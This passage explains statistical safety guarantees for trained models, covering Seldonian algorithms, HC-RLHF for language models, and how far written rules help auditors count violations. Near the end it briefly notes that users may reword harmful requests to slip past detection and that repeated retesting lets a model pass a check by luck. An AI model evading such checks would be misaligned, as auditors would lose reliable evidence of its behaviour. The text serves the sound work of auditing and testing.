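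A model can also pass while one group of users fares much worse. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are about common medicines and lead to 16 violations, while the other 200 are about rare medicines and lead to 64. The overall violation rate is 8%, but it is 2% for common medicines and 32% for rare ones. To test a separate limit for rare medicines, the auditor would need enough questions about them.

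### Making the test part of training

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed building a test like this into the training algorithm. They call the resulting methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, with values of zero or less counting as acceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm $a$ produces from data $D$, the requirement is

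$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

For the dose model, $g$ would be the rate of answers without a caution minus 0.1. The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a candidate model and the rest to calculate an upper bound on $g$. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

A candidate that only just meets the limit will often fail the test. A dose model with a true rate of 8% would pass about 74% of the time with 1,000 test replies and about 38% with 300. If training aimed for 6%, the chance of passing with 300 replies would rise to about 86%. Seldonian algorithms therefore look for candidates that are likely to pass, even if they do somewhat worse on other goals.

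Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements after one to five months of simulated data. In a second test, they predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, while the Seldonian versions kept the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

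Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adapted the idea to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts from Safe RLHF, which limits the average of a learned cost. It makes the limit deliberately pessimistic during training by adding a margin:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c] \le \tau$$

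Here $\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c]$ is the standard deviation of the costs, $\tau$ is the limit, and $K(\delta)$ grows as the developer demands more confidence and shrinks as the samples get larger. The trained model must then pass a test on prompts held back from training.

In 30 runs with $\delta = 0.1$, every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Thirty runs without a failure are just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

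The guarantee covers only the learned cost, and a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful replies. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. People would still have to judge the language model's replies to find out how often they are harmful.

Repeated attempts also weaken the assurance, because a developer whose model fails may retrain it and test again. If 20 successive models were all slightly over the limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

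The guarantee also lapses when the inputs change. In the sample of 1,000 replies, 20% of the questions were about rare medicines. If that share rose to 40%, the overall rate of violations would go from 8% to 14%, although the model had not changed. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, and warn that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test on recent questions. Even then, a test that counts cautions won't detect wrong doses. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework likewise can't prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never thought to define.

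### Whether readable rules provide assurance

There are serious reasons not to treat a readable rule as evidence of safety. The rule affects behaviour only through training, and each step can go wrong. A grader can accept an irrelevant sentence as a caution, or the network can satisfy the rule through a reasoning shortcut. Zhang and colleagues collected 26,295 requests on which five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, although OpenAI trained all of them to follow the same specification. An auditor could not have predicted a particular model's answer by reading that specification. A clear rule may even do harm if it reassures people so much that they skip testing, or if the developer trains the model on situations close to those in the test.

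A readable rule gives outsiders a claim they can disprove. If the developer promises that a dose model will omit the caution in at most 10% of replies and an auditor finds 20%, the developer has failed by its own standard. Training on comparisons states no such limit, so a dose model trained that way could omit the caution in 20.7% of replies without breaking any stated requirement. Principles recovered from the comparisons describe, imperfectly, what labellers chose, but they don't commit the developer to any rate.

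A written rule also helps developers locate a fault. They can rewrite the definition of a caution if it was too loose, replace the detector if it missed violations, or train further if training fell short of the limit. A reward model's bad score could come from the labellers, their instructions, the choice of replies or the fitting, and these causes are harder to tell apart.

This defence works best for requirements that different people would count the same way, and is much weaker for a principle such as factual accuracy. When a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change and the model supplied one, o3 graded the reply as compliant with the specification, while Claude 4 Sonnet graded it as a violation because it left out established theories. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to decide where a specification needs tighter definitions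 or more examples. For the dose model, that would mean giving several people the same replies, finding the ones they classify differently, and settling those cases in writing before anyone counts violations.
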